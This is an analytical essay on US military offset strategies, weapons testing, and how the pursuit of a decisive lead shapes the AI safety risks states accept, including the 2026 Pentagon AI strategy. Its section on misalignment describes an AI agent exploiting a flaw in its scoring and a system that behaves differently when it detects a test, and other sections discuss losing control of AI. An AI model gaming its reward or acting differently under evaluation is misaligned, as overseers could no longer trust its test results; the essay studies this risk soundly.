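# How the Pursuit of Decisive Military Advantage Affects the AI Safety Risks States Accept

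## What an offset strategy is and where safety enters

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, by leading in a technology and in how to use it. By the usual count, the United States has adopted three: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s, and artificial intelligence and autonomous systems from 2014. Their advocates have often hoped for a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to win a conflict or deter one. A state that wants such a lead must choose how much testing to require before its forces rely on a new system. That choice partly reflects its risk tolerance, which is the chance and size of accidental harm it accepts when it fields the system.

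### Offsetting and matching

The alternative to an offset is to match the opponent weapon for weapon. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Robert Work gave these figures in a speech when he was deputy secretary of defense, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). Europe was still rebuilding and the U.S. government wanted to balance its budget, so Eisenhower cut military manpower and relied on the American lead in nuclear weapons.

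In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, an interview with Manea (2018), Work traced the habit further back, to the Second World War. American planners thought that victory would take more than 200 infantry divisions. Their leaders stopped at 90, kept the remaining men in the factories, and counted on air power to make up the difference. The plan nearly failed in 1944, when the Army ran out of infantry during the Battle of the Bulge and rushed untrained troops to the front. A state that offsets gives up the extra forces that would protect it if the technology fell short. It therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the technology works, but also a reason to field it soon, because it is short of forces until it does.

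An offset strategy involves more than new equipment. Ylli Bajraktari, a former aide to Work, described the idea to Manea (2025) as "changing the paradigm of competition rather than competing symmetrically", which includes changing how forces operate and imposing costs on the rival. A state could use an offset only to cancel its opponent's advantage, without seeking a decisive lead, but Work wanted more. He accepted parity in strategic nuclear weapons as stabilizing, but told Manea that parity in conventional forces was undesirable and that the United States preferred clear "overmatch".

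### The three American offsets

| Offset | Dates | Problem | Technology | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | From 1953 | Larger Soviet ground forces in Europe | Tactical and strategic nuclear weapons | "New Look" in the 1950s; numbered in 2014 |
| Second | Mid-1970s to late 1980s | Soviet nuclear parity, together with larger conventional forces | Guided munitions, long-range sensors, stealth | An "offset" to Defense Secretary Harold Brown and a few others; numbered in 2014 |
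| Third | 2014 to 2018 | Chinese and Russian missiles and air defenses that threaten US forces far from home | AI and autonomous systems, though advocates differed on the list | Robert Work's label; Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the effort on November 15, 2014 |

Each lead shrank as rivals responded. Once the Soviet Union had built up its own nuclear forces, the American threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons lost credibility. The US defense department then looked for a conventional way to stop Soviet armor. A research program begun in 1973 recommended conventional weapons with a "near-zero miss". The best-known project that grew out of it, Assault Breaker, linked airborne sensors that could find tank columns far behind the front to missiles that scattered guided anti-armor munitions over them. According to Work, a successful demonstration in 1982 helped persuade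 the Soviet General Staff that such weapons could do the same job as tactical nuclear weapons. By 2014 China and Russia had their own guided weapons and sensor networks, and Work proposed using AI to regain the lead.

The offset strategies were numbered only in retrospect. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration had spoken of a First Offset. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study, traces the numbering to a talk by Paul Kaminski, a leader of the stealth program in the 1970s. In a video of the talk posted in January 2014, Kaminski described an "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice. Work watched it and presented his own program as the third. One senior intelligence official who worked with him called the story of the earlier offsets a useful "myth" that gave people permission to think differently.

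Treating the three offsets as comparable cases means accepting Work's selection. He wanted precedents that would win support, and he chose two that Americans remember as successes. His list leaves out the ambitious modernization programs of the 1990s and 2000s, such as the Army's Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Gentile and colleagues partly defend separating the offsets from these programs, because the offsets addressed a specific military problem and the programs did not. They also point out that the two early successes are unproven, because the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe and the Iraqi army that the United States defeated with precision weapons in 1991 was a much weaker opponent.

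The three offsets also differ in kind. Eisenhower drew on a lead that his country already held, while Brown and his colleagues had to develop much of theirs. In the third offset, Work faced several rivals at once and depended on commercial firms for the technology. He expected no single lead to last, so he described a strategy under constant revision. If he was right, the pressure to hurry will not end on its own. Comparison is still reasonable because Tomes (2015), in *Trading Space and Time in the Cold War Offset Strategy*, finds a similar operational problem behind the second and third offsets, in which rivals' long-range weapons leave American forces little time to react. It is safest to use the three episodes to study how officials make decisions about testing, since they are too few and too deliberately chosen to yield an average effect.

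### From trial to fielding, and where time can be saved

The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out several kinds of test for a new American weapon. The contractor tests components and prototypes. Developmental tests then show whether the design meets its technical requirements. In operational tests, ordinary military users try a version representative of the production model under realistic combat conditions and against the threats they expect to meet. Live fire tests show what happens when munitions hit the system, or when the system hits its target. The results inform decisions to produce and field the weapon, and further tests can follow as it changes.

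Each military service has its own agency to run operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, here called the operational test office, oversees these agencies' work. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of those who build them. It chooses programs for an oversight list, monitors their tests and reports on the results. Safety is formally only one of fifteen considerations under "operational suitability", along with maintainability and the design of the human interface.

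The simplest way to save time is to run fewer tests or test in fewer conditions. The instruction lets planners fit the amount of testing to the risk, which is sensible for a small upgrade, but they may underestimate the risk of a weapon that somebody wants quickly.

Another way is concurrency, which means producing or fielding a weapon while it is still being developed and tested. Later tests may expose a flaw in equipment that units already have. The F-117 stealth aircraft took this kind of shortened route. It was a special access program, a classified program open only to a named list of people. According to *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth* (Tomes, 2015), the Pentagon put it on a delivery schedule outside the normal development and testing processes, and the first operational aircraft arrived in 1982. Tomes considers the aircraft a great success, so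 a shortened route is poor evidence by itself that a state fielded a bad weapon.

Officials can also waive a required test. They can achieve much the same effect, with less notice, by choosing a procurement route where the requirement applies less clearly. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track for prototypes and early fielding. Staff of the operational test office told the US Congress's audit agency, GAO (2026), that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live fire tests. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programs as of February 2026.

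Finally, a state can keep its rules but weaken the office that does the evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programs under oversight had stayed between 237 and 266 for several years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. In August 2026 members of Congress demanded an explanation after the office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

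Programs also left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The auditors warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls but, according to Military Times, confirmed no such case. Hegseth's order promised $300 million in annual savings as well as better readiness, so saving money may explain the cut as well as rivalry does. In a speech that November, however, he openly accepted the trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

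Programs can sometimes save time without verifying less. GAO has urged the Pentagon to involve testers in a program's planning and to test in repeated rounds, with computer models that mirror the real system. Engineers who find a fault early can fix it while the design is still cheap to change. A shorter schedule is therefore weak evidence of lower standards unless we also know what the testers skipped.

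### Why a learned system is harder to verify

The designer of a fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, can specify when it should fire, for example after a certain acceleration, then a delay, then contact. Testers can check each condition, and they have good grounds in physics for inferring what happens between the points they tried. A missile is far more complicated, but its designers still work from a specification of how it should fly.

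Developers of a learned AI system specify much less. They supply examples or a simulated environment, along with a measure of success, and an optimization procedure adjusts the numerical weights, possibly billions of them, that determine the system's behavior. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished system distinguishes a tank from a bus, so it can't be checked against what the commander wanted, and testers have to work mostly from the system's outputs.

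How much testers can learn from a system's outputs depends partly on the number of trials. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so 3,000 flawless trials support a failure rate below one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. That assumption is tolerable for a fuze whose working conditions are known, but poor for a drone that must recognize vehicles in any weather and among any civilian traffic, against an enemy looking for images that fool it.

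Updates add to the problem because retraining can change behavior unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix. Strictly speaking, the count of successful trials therefore restarts with each version. The Department of Defense instruction addresses a general form of this problem by requiring a review of earlier test data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. Yet programs on the department's software track must deliver a first usable version within a year of receiving funds, and new capabilities at least annually after that. The department has issued separate guidance for AI, including a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems listed in DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

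AI has one advantage in testing, because a simulator can run millions of software trials, whereas each missile test uses up a missile. But it is hard to show that the simulator resembles the battlefield in the respects that matter. Unverified behavior is what a system may do in conditions that nobody has tested or analyzed. Older weapons had some, but learned systems have more, and the Third Offset gave them tasks in which a person may have no time to intervene. Work told Manea that humans would supervise most decisions, but that machines would make some of them in cyber defense, electronic warfare and missile defense.

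### Malfunction, accident and misalignment

"Unsafe" can describe three different troubles with a weapon, and a test that catches one may miss the others.

A malfunction is a failure to work, such as a missile missing its target or a classifier overlooking a tank. The state that fielded the weapon is the one that loses battles and soldiers, so even a government indifferent to everyone else has a motive to test for malfunctions. That motive is weaker if the weapon is mainly meant to deter, because a faulty weapon can deter for years without anyone finding out that it doesn't work.

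An accident is unintended harm to the state's own side or to bystanders. A weapon can be very effective and still be prone to accidents. Locks that prevent a warhead from exploding in storage may occasionally also prevent it from exploding when ordered to. Removing them makes the warhead more likely to work on command but also more likely to explode by accident. This trade-off was most severe in the early nuclear arsenal. A hurried state can neglect accidents more easily than malfunctions because bystanders suffer part of the harm and have no say in how the weapon is tested.

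An AI system is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned when it pursues aims that nobody intended. A misaligned system can still work very well. For example, an agent trained to score highly in a simulated battle might learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring, and then behave the same way in the field. More capability usually reduces malfunctions, but it can make misalignment more dangerous, because a capable system pursues the wrong aim more effectively. Such a system may also be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, in which case even a long run of successful trials would be weak evidence of how it will behave in the field.

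Fuzes and bombers had no goals that could be misaligned, so the history of the earlier offsets is direct evidence only about malfunction and accident. It can show whether officials in a hurry waived tests and what they told themselves about the risk, but not how much harm the same habits would do with a misaligned AI system.

### The question in testable form

Verification is easier to observe than risk tolerance. Researchers can examine how many trials a state required, how closely they resembled combat, whether the evaluator was independent of the builder, and whether fielding waited for the results. It is harder to attribute a change in any of these to the pursuit of a decisive lead. States usually seek such a lead when they feel threatened, and a threatened state may hurry even if it only wants to catch up. New technologies also arrive before anyone knows how to test them, whatever the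 motive for buying them. A fair comparison would vary only whether the state seeks a decisive lead, and hold constant the threat, the novelty of the weapon, the money available and the harm a failure could cause. It would then test whether a state that seeks such a lead demands less verification, more, or the same amount.

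## The view that seeking a decisive lead erodes caution

Many writers on AI policy expect a state that seeks a decisive lead to demand less verification than it otherwise would. They tend to conflate two claims. The first is that new military technology grows more dangerous as states compete over it, however carefully they test it. The second is that officials knowingly accept more danger when they think winning matters enough.

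### Superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the first claim in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He asked officials who wanted technological superiority to stop equating it with security, though he did not ask them to give it up. Superiority helps deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents.

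Danzig expected accidents with AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems because these technologies are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Small faults can combine in many ways in a complex system. If the system is also opaque and novel, its operators can't see why it acted as it did and have little experience to guide them. Systems that interact, perhaps with an opponent's, can behave in ways that no designer built into any one of them. Enemies can also sabotage these systems. Danzig predicted that the American national security establishment would, on a number of occasions, "lose control of what it creates".

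Danzig also expected rivals to copy American advances quickly, with lower safety standards and less money for safety. A pathogen or AI system that escaped from a foreign laboratory could then harm Americans too. He concluded that progress toward superiority would probably raise the risk of losing control, but he conceded that nobody could reliably estimate that risk, which makes his conclusion hard to test.

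The Pentagon's usual reassurance was that a human would remain "in the loop" and make the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this safeguard was of little and declining benefit. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with him, explains that modern commanders see most of a battle through screens, so a person who approves a strike using the machine's own data is hardly an independent check on it. Danzig's historical example was Germany in 1914, where the Kaiser had the final say but no usable alternative. When he asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that the mobilization plan was too intricate to change. Danzig also pointed out that no military test can fully reproduce what an enemy will do, whereas developers can test self-driving cars on public roads.

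Most of Danzig's remedies apply before testing begins. He wanted designers to plan for failure and recovery, with red teams (outside critics who look for weaknesses) and built-in off switches. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear program, had such a switch and was set to shut down after a certain time. Danzig also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used as director of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Before starting a program, its sponsors had to consider how soon a rival could weaponize the technology, whether they would regret developing it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence services might misread it. Danzig also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and common contingency plans.

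Almost all of Danzig's argument could hold for a government that never relaxed its testing. He gave reasons to expect more accidents, but a government can face more danger without becoming more willing to accept it. His argument also applies to a state that adopts the same technology only to keep up. The wish for a decisive lead matters to his case mainly because it brings the technology into service sooner.

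### Race talk and risk thresholds

Talk of an AI race, as well as weapons themselves, may lead states to rush. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from those of actually having one. They were concerned that people would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. For example, officials who wrongly believe that a rival is racing might shorten their own trials to keep up. If the rival notices and does the same, the two states will then be in the race that the officials had imagined.

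Ó hÉigeartaigh later co-wrote a 2026 paper on how American companies used the idea, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on it. In 2024 California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Yet China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

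The campaign shows that talk of a race is a convenient argument against mandatory testing, but not that the argument changed any official's mind. The critics also have a backer. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for Danzig's report and is Transformer's main funder.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, look for this loss of caution in technical standards. They trace risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act, to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers set comparable limits for equipment. The strictest of the four "safety integrity levels" that Khlaaf and Myers West list allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone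 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Governments have agreed on no such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean filling this gap with their own looser standards and using a supposed race with China to justify them. For example, a safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. AI companies have used the term for broader claims, such as that a model would not try to undermine its developers' safety measures. An officer told that a model has a safety case might wrongly assume that someone has shown it to be fit for choosing targets.

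Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose AI models for military use. They say it measured the models' general capabilities when it should have built on established safety practice. A new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then took over. The Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

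The change in vocabulary is easier to establish than its cause. Evaluators who face a model with thousands of possible uses might well resort to general tests even if their country had no rival. Starr's thresholds also fit the view poorly, since he developed them during a nuclear arms race. But his limit applied to power stations in a democracy, where nearby residents could complain and vote, so it is weak evidence of how much risk the same government accepted with warheads.

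### A double-digit risk

Khlaaf and Myers West regard warnings that AI could escape human control as speculative and part of the pretext for lower standards. Others who think that seeking a decisive lead erodes caution consider loss of control the main danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence, provoke a war by joining the race, or lose control of what it builds. Even governments that try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

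Rendall and colleagues argue that much depends on whether the winner could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. If officials believe it could, even responsible ones may cut corners. They quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which predicts that officials could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The paper compares this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Wang had himself helped to make falling behind seem unacceptable when, according to Transformer, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

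It takes surprisingly little to make such a gamble look reasonable. Suppose that a government can either be careful and fall behind, or hurry and win unless it loses control, which happens with probability *p*. Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the value of lagging and *C* the value of losing control. Hurrying has the higher expected value if

*p* < (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *C*).

The largest acceptable risk is how much worse lagging is than winning, divided by how much worse losing control of AI is than winning. An official who thinks lagging is a tenth as bad as losing control will accept a risk of up to 10 percent, and one who thinks it is a thousandth as bad will accept up to 0.1 percent. Someone who sincerely believes "better dead than Red" will accept any risk. The formula overstates the case for hurrying because it assumes that a state that hurries is certain to beat its rival.

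The prediction remains conditional, and Rendall and colleagues identify no official who has accepted a double-digit risk. They also doubt that the US government has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chip exports, including those to China.

### Four mechanisms and the evidence against them

The view relies on four mechanisms: states value winning more, deadlines get shorter, part of the harm falls on others, and people who object lose standing. Each can operate without the others, so evidence against one may not weaken the rest.

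The formula above describes the effect of placing a higher value on winning. The case for this effect would be weaker if governments tested potentially decisive weapons at least as thoroughly as similar weapons that promised only a modest gain. But a decisive weapon may also do more harm if it fails, so a government that tests both equally may be accepting more risk with the decisive one.

Deadlines can reduce testing even if nobody's values change. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment work and to draw money away from safety research. Their case would be weaker if hurried programs ran as many trials, in as many conditions, as unhurried ones, which could happen if the hurried programs started testing earlier or the unhurried ones skipped just as much. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a competing explanation for some failures, tracing military accidents to flaws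 in how armed forces buy and develop software. It discusses the navigation software on the USS *John S. McCain*, a destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017. If such flaws are as common in programs with no rival to beat, deadlines explain less than this view implies.

A lead might also give a state more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues respond that this assumes the leader wants to use its lead for safety. They find little sign that the Trump administration, which has said it seeks "global AI dominance", wants to do so. Their argument would be weaker if leading states had regularly slowed down for testing.

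A government also has less reason to prevent an accident if other countries will suffer much of the harm. If this matters in practice, states should take more care with systems that mainly endanger their own troops than with equally dangerous ones that mainly endanger foreigners. Evidence against the mechanism would include states taking equal care with both, or being willing to make a rival's weapons safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But it was partly protecting itself, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The episode supports Danzig's hope that rivals can cooperate on shared dangers, but it does not show how much a state cares about accidents that harm only others.

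Finally, competition may make caution look weak or disloyal. In a 2025 speech that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Something similar may happen abroad. The US government's 2025 AI plan opens by describing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

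These examples involve politicians and activists, and none shows that a weapons tester lost a job or softened a finding. Better evidence would come from the careers of testers who objected to a weapon that their leaders considered decisive. If they usually kept their authority and sometimes delayed the weapon, that would be evidence against the mechanism. An absence of recorded objections would be harder to interpret, because the testers might have been satisfied or might have decided it was safer to keep quiet.

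### Fear or ambition

All four mechanisms could also operate in a state that fears defeat but has no wish to dominate anyone, since it too may place a high value on winning, set short deadlines, ignore harm to foreigners and resent objections. If fear causes both the haste and the search for a decisive lead, a state that gave up the search would still hurry. This is the most serious objection to the view, because the cases that seem to support the view, including the American offsets, usually also involve a frightening opponent.

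Defenders of this view can reply that one side's ambition often causes the other's fear. A state that seeks a decisive lead threatens its rival, whose defensive response then alarms the first state. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. The prospect of a decisive lead also intensifies fear, because states could tolerate falling slightly behind if no rival could turn a small lead into lasting dominance.

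Rendall and colleagues add that American fear of China's AI ambitions may be exaggerated, since they find little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, likewise considers the idea of a race an oversimplification of both countries' goals. This part of the reply is more convincing for superintelligence than for battlefield AI, because China may have no plan to build a superintelligence and still have missiles and drones that an American planner is right to worry about.

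The two explanations imply different behavior from a state that is comfortably ahead. If fear drives the haste, testing would become more thorough as the rival falls back. Officials driven by the wish for dominance would keep cutting tests to extend their lead even when no opponent is close. But clear cases may be hard to find, because an official who expects every lead to be temporary, as Work did, can feel threatened even when far ahead.

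## The view that delay is the greater danger

Some officials and analysts accept that states seeking a military lead will tolerate more accidents, but they don't consider this a loss of caution. They argue that slow testing can be reckless because soldiers must fight without the weapon while trials continue, and that a government ignores this danger if it counts only the harm the weapon could do by failing. In their view, a state should tolerate more risk from its own weapons as the danger of losing a war grows.

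### What waiting costs

The argument is easiest to see in Ukraine. Before 2022, the Ukrainian authorities took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that they now take as little as two weeks. He also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. If a brigade launches 1,000 drones a month, at least 500 fewer reach their targets each month it waits for this navigation.

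Testing takes money as well as time. According to RAND figures cited by Steckler, it accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. A long program also does not guarantee a sound product. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent request from the field. It first flew a year later, then went through six more years of development and assessment before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. A series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft.

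In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn apply the argument to the United States. They argue that when American forces had an uncontested technological edge, the Pentagon's main risks in buying weapons were overspending and moving faster than the services could absorb, but that the greater risk now is falling behind, especially China. They broadly support the reforms that Hegseth announced in November 2025, when he called an 85 percent solution available today "infinitely better than an unachievable 100 percent solution". They also warn that the reforms will fail if they undermine the tests that show whether a weapon works.

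A state that relies on an offset is especially vulnerable to delay, because it is short of forces until the new weapon arrives. A rival's decisive lead would be worse still, because the state might never be able to catch up. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarizes a Harvard debate in which students defending the Trump administration's AI strategy called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk. They preferred adopting an imperfect strategy now to waiting for a perfect one.

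The danger of delay depends on how likely war is during the trials. Suppose a weapon will serve for ten years, a major war has a 3 percent chance of starting in any year, and six more months of trials would reveal any serious flaw. Waiting leaves the force without the weapon for those six months, when the chance of war is about 1.5 percent. Fielding it at once could leave a flaw in place for ten years, with about a 26 percent chance of war in that time. If a flawed weapon is no better than none, waiting is safer whenever the chance of a serious flaw exceeds about 6 percent.

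The answer changes if early users would find and fix the flaw within a year. Then the flaw matters only if war breaks out in that year, and waiting is safer only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 50 percent. The case for fielding early in peacetime depends heavily on how fast users discover faults. Ukraine is already at war, so every month without a useful weapon is sure to do harm. But the calculation covers only malfunctions. A system that kills bystanders or pursues the wrong aim can be worse than no system, which strengthens the case for waiting.

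### Learning from use

Advocates of early fielding think that users discover faults very fast, because at the front they can see how the enemy jams or deceives a weapon, while engineers running a trial have to guess. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the think tank Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes how the United States might overtake China by learning, integrating new systems and replacing failures faster, rather than by trying to match China's state-led mobilization. Steckler found that some American drone makers whose products had struggled early in Ukraine did better once they developed and tested them on the battlefield. A Ukrainian soldier explained how units there handle a bad drone: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

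Learning about drones' weaknesses in combat works because the drones are cheap and plentiful, and a human pilot still flies most of them. The American Switchblade drone shows the drawback of relying on this. The Pentagon fielded it fairly quickly under its Replicator program, but early tests had not prepared it for the jamming in Ukraine, and it underperformed.

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, is the best historical case for learning by flying. The CIA and the Air Force ran it together under the cover name Discoverer. According to Kenneth Greer's secret history, which the CIA (1995) later released, the program launched twelve rockets between February 1959 and June 1960 and recovered no film from orbit. Eight of the rockets carried cameras. Four of these never reached orbit, the camera or film failed on three, and the last was lost because its spin rockets malfunctioned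 when the film capsule was due to return.

Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, called it "a most heartbreaking business". A test pilot can describe what went wrong with an aircraft, but Bissell's engineers had only radio data from a machine they would never see again. They inferred the fault, tried to fix it and launched another rocket. If that one failed in the same way, they knew their inference was wrong.

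The engineers solved the problems. Acetate film tore in the vacuum of space, so Eastman Kodak supplied polyester film instead. Spin rockets tended to explode, so cold gas jets replaced them. In August 1960 a ship recovered the thirteenth Discoverer's capsule from the Pacific. The next flight returned film that showed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 spy plane missions combined. That flight came less than four months after the Soviets shot down a U-2, ending U-2 flights over their territory.

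The program could tolerate a dozen failures for several reasons. The satellites carried no crew, and they launched southward over the ocean so that debris from an early failure would not fall on towns. By early 1959 the program was ready to launch about once a month. The hardware was expensive enough that Bissell had to keep asking for more money, but losing it mattered little compared with the need to resolve intelligence agencies' wide disagreement about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. No commander relied on the satellites while they were failing. Failures were also obvious, because they left no film to look at.

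Officials still cite CORONA when they ask for more risk tolerance. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Needs More Risk Tolerance, Says NRO Director*, Betty Sapp, then director of the US spy satellite agency, recalled that CORONA's designers kept trying instead of stopping to review early failures. In Greer's account, however, the managers suspended launches from November 1959 to February 1960 to find out what was going wrong, and a panel of consultants told them to test components repeatedly before assembling them. After another failure in April 1960, they stopped again, then replaced the camera with instruments on the next two flights to learn why recoveries kept failing. CORONA is good evidence for launching before everything works, but its managers also increased testing along the way.

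### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

The AI strategy issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, is the plainest official statement that delay is the greater danger. The six-page memorandum, which Hegseth signed, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He instructed officials to treat the dangers of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the same case when he said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026).

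Hegseth set deadlines to put the principle into practice. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which manages the Pentagon's work on AI, to arrange with companies for their newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. A company's ability to meet this schedule would be a "primary procurement criterion". He also launched seven "pace-setting projects", each with a first demonstration due in six months. One would give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help commanders with tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

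The memorandum lists "blockers", policies that slow experiments and fielding. They include rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring, as well as test and evaluation, certification, and "authorizations to operate", the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network. Michael was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth presented the strategy at a SpaceX site in Texas and said that such barriers, including testing, were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* is the official account of the speech.

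The Chief Digital and AI Office had to report every month on how quickly the projects deployed systems, and to rank a wider group of AI programs by speed and impact. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon will therefore reward adoption rather than reliability. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and said funding would follow them. But he did not ask for a count of errors or accidents, unless the planned benchmarks for "model objectivity" turn out to include one.

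Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A company could still say it thought its model was unfit for choosing targets, but it could not use the contract to forbid the military from using it that way.

### Speed and assurance in the June memorandum

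On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, which set a policy for all the national security agencies. He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also told them to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter a system that forces depend on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly acted against the policy.

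Trump also required agencies to ensure that every system they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously. The definitions are fairly strict. A robust system keeps performing in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions, so the term extends to unverified behavior. Steerability means that people can shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means that operators can monitor and correct a system.

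Trump gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security and to update procurement so that new models would arrive quickly. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. He also asked for research on reliability and control, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress pays for it.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks that Trump treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. In a separate assessment, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had supported Hegseth's procurement reforms, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admitted. But he doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the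 memo's provisions on responsibility.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) are more critical in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, objecting that Trump made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. He named the officials who must write the testing methods, but not who should decide whether a system has passed. He also did not settle what happens if a model cannot be both ready within a month and adequately tested. The timing favors speed, because Hegseth announced the 30-day target almost nine months before the standard testing methods were due. Formally, the president's policy prevails, since he ordered the Pentagon to align its guidance with it.

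### What the comparison leaves out

Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment compares two risks, but he estimated neither. He told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war", which in effect treats war as certain and makes any delay look harmful. The United States was at war with Iran within weeks. But as Steckler points out, Americans usually fight overseas and without their country's survival at stake, so the comparison with Ukraine only partly applies.
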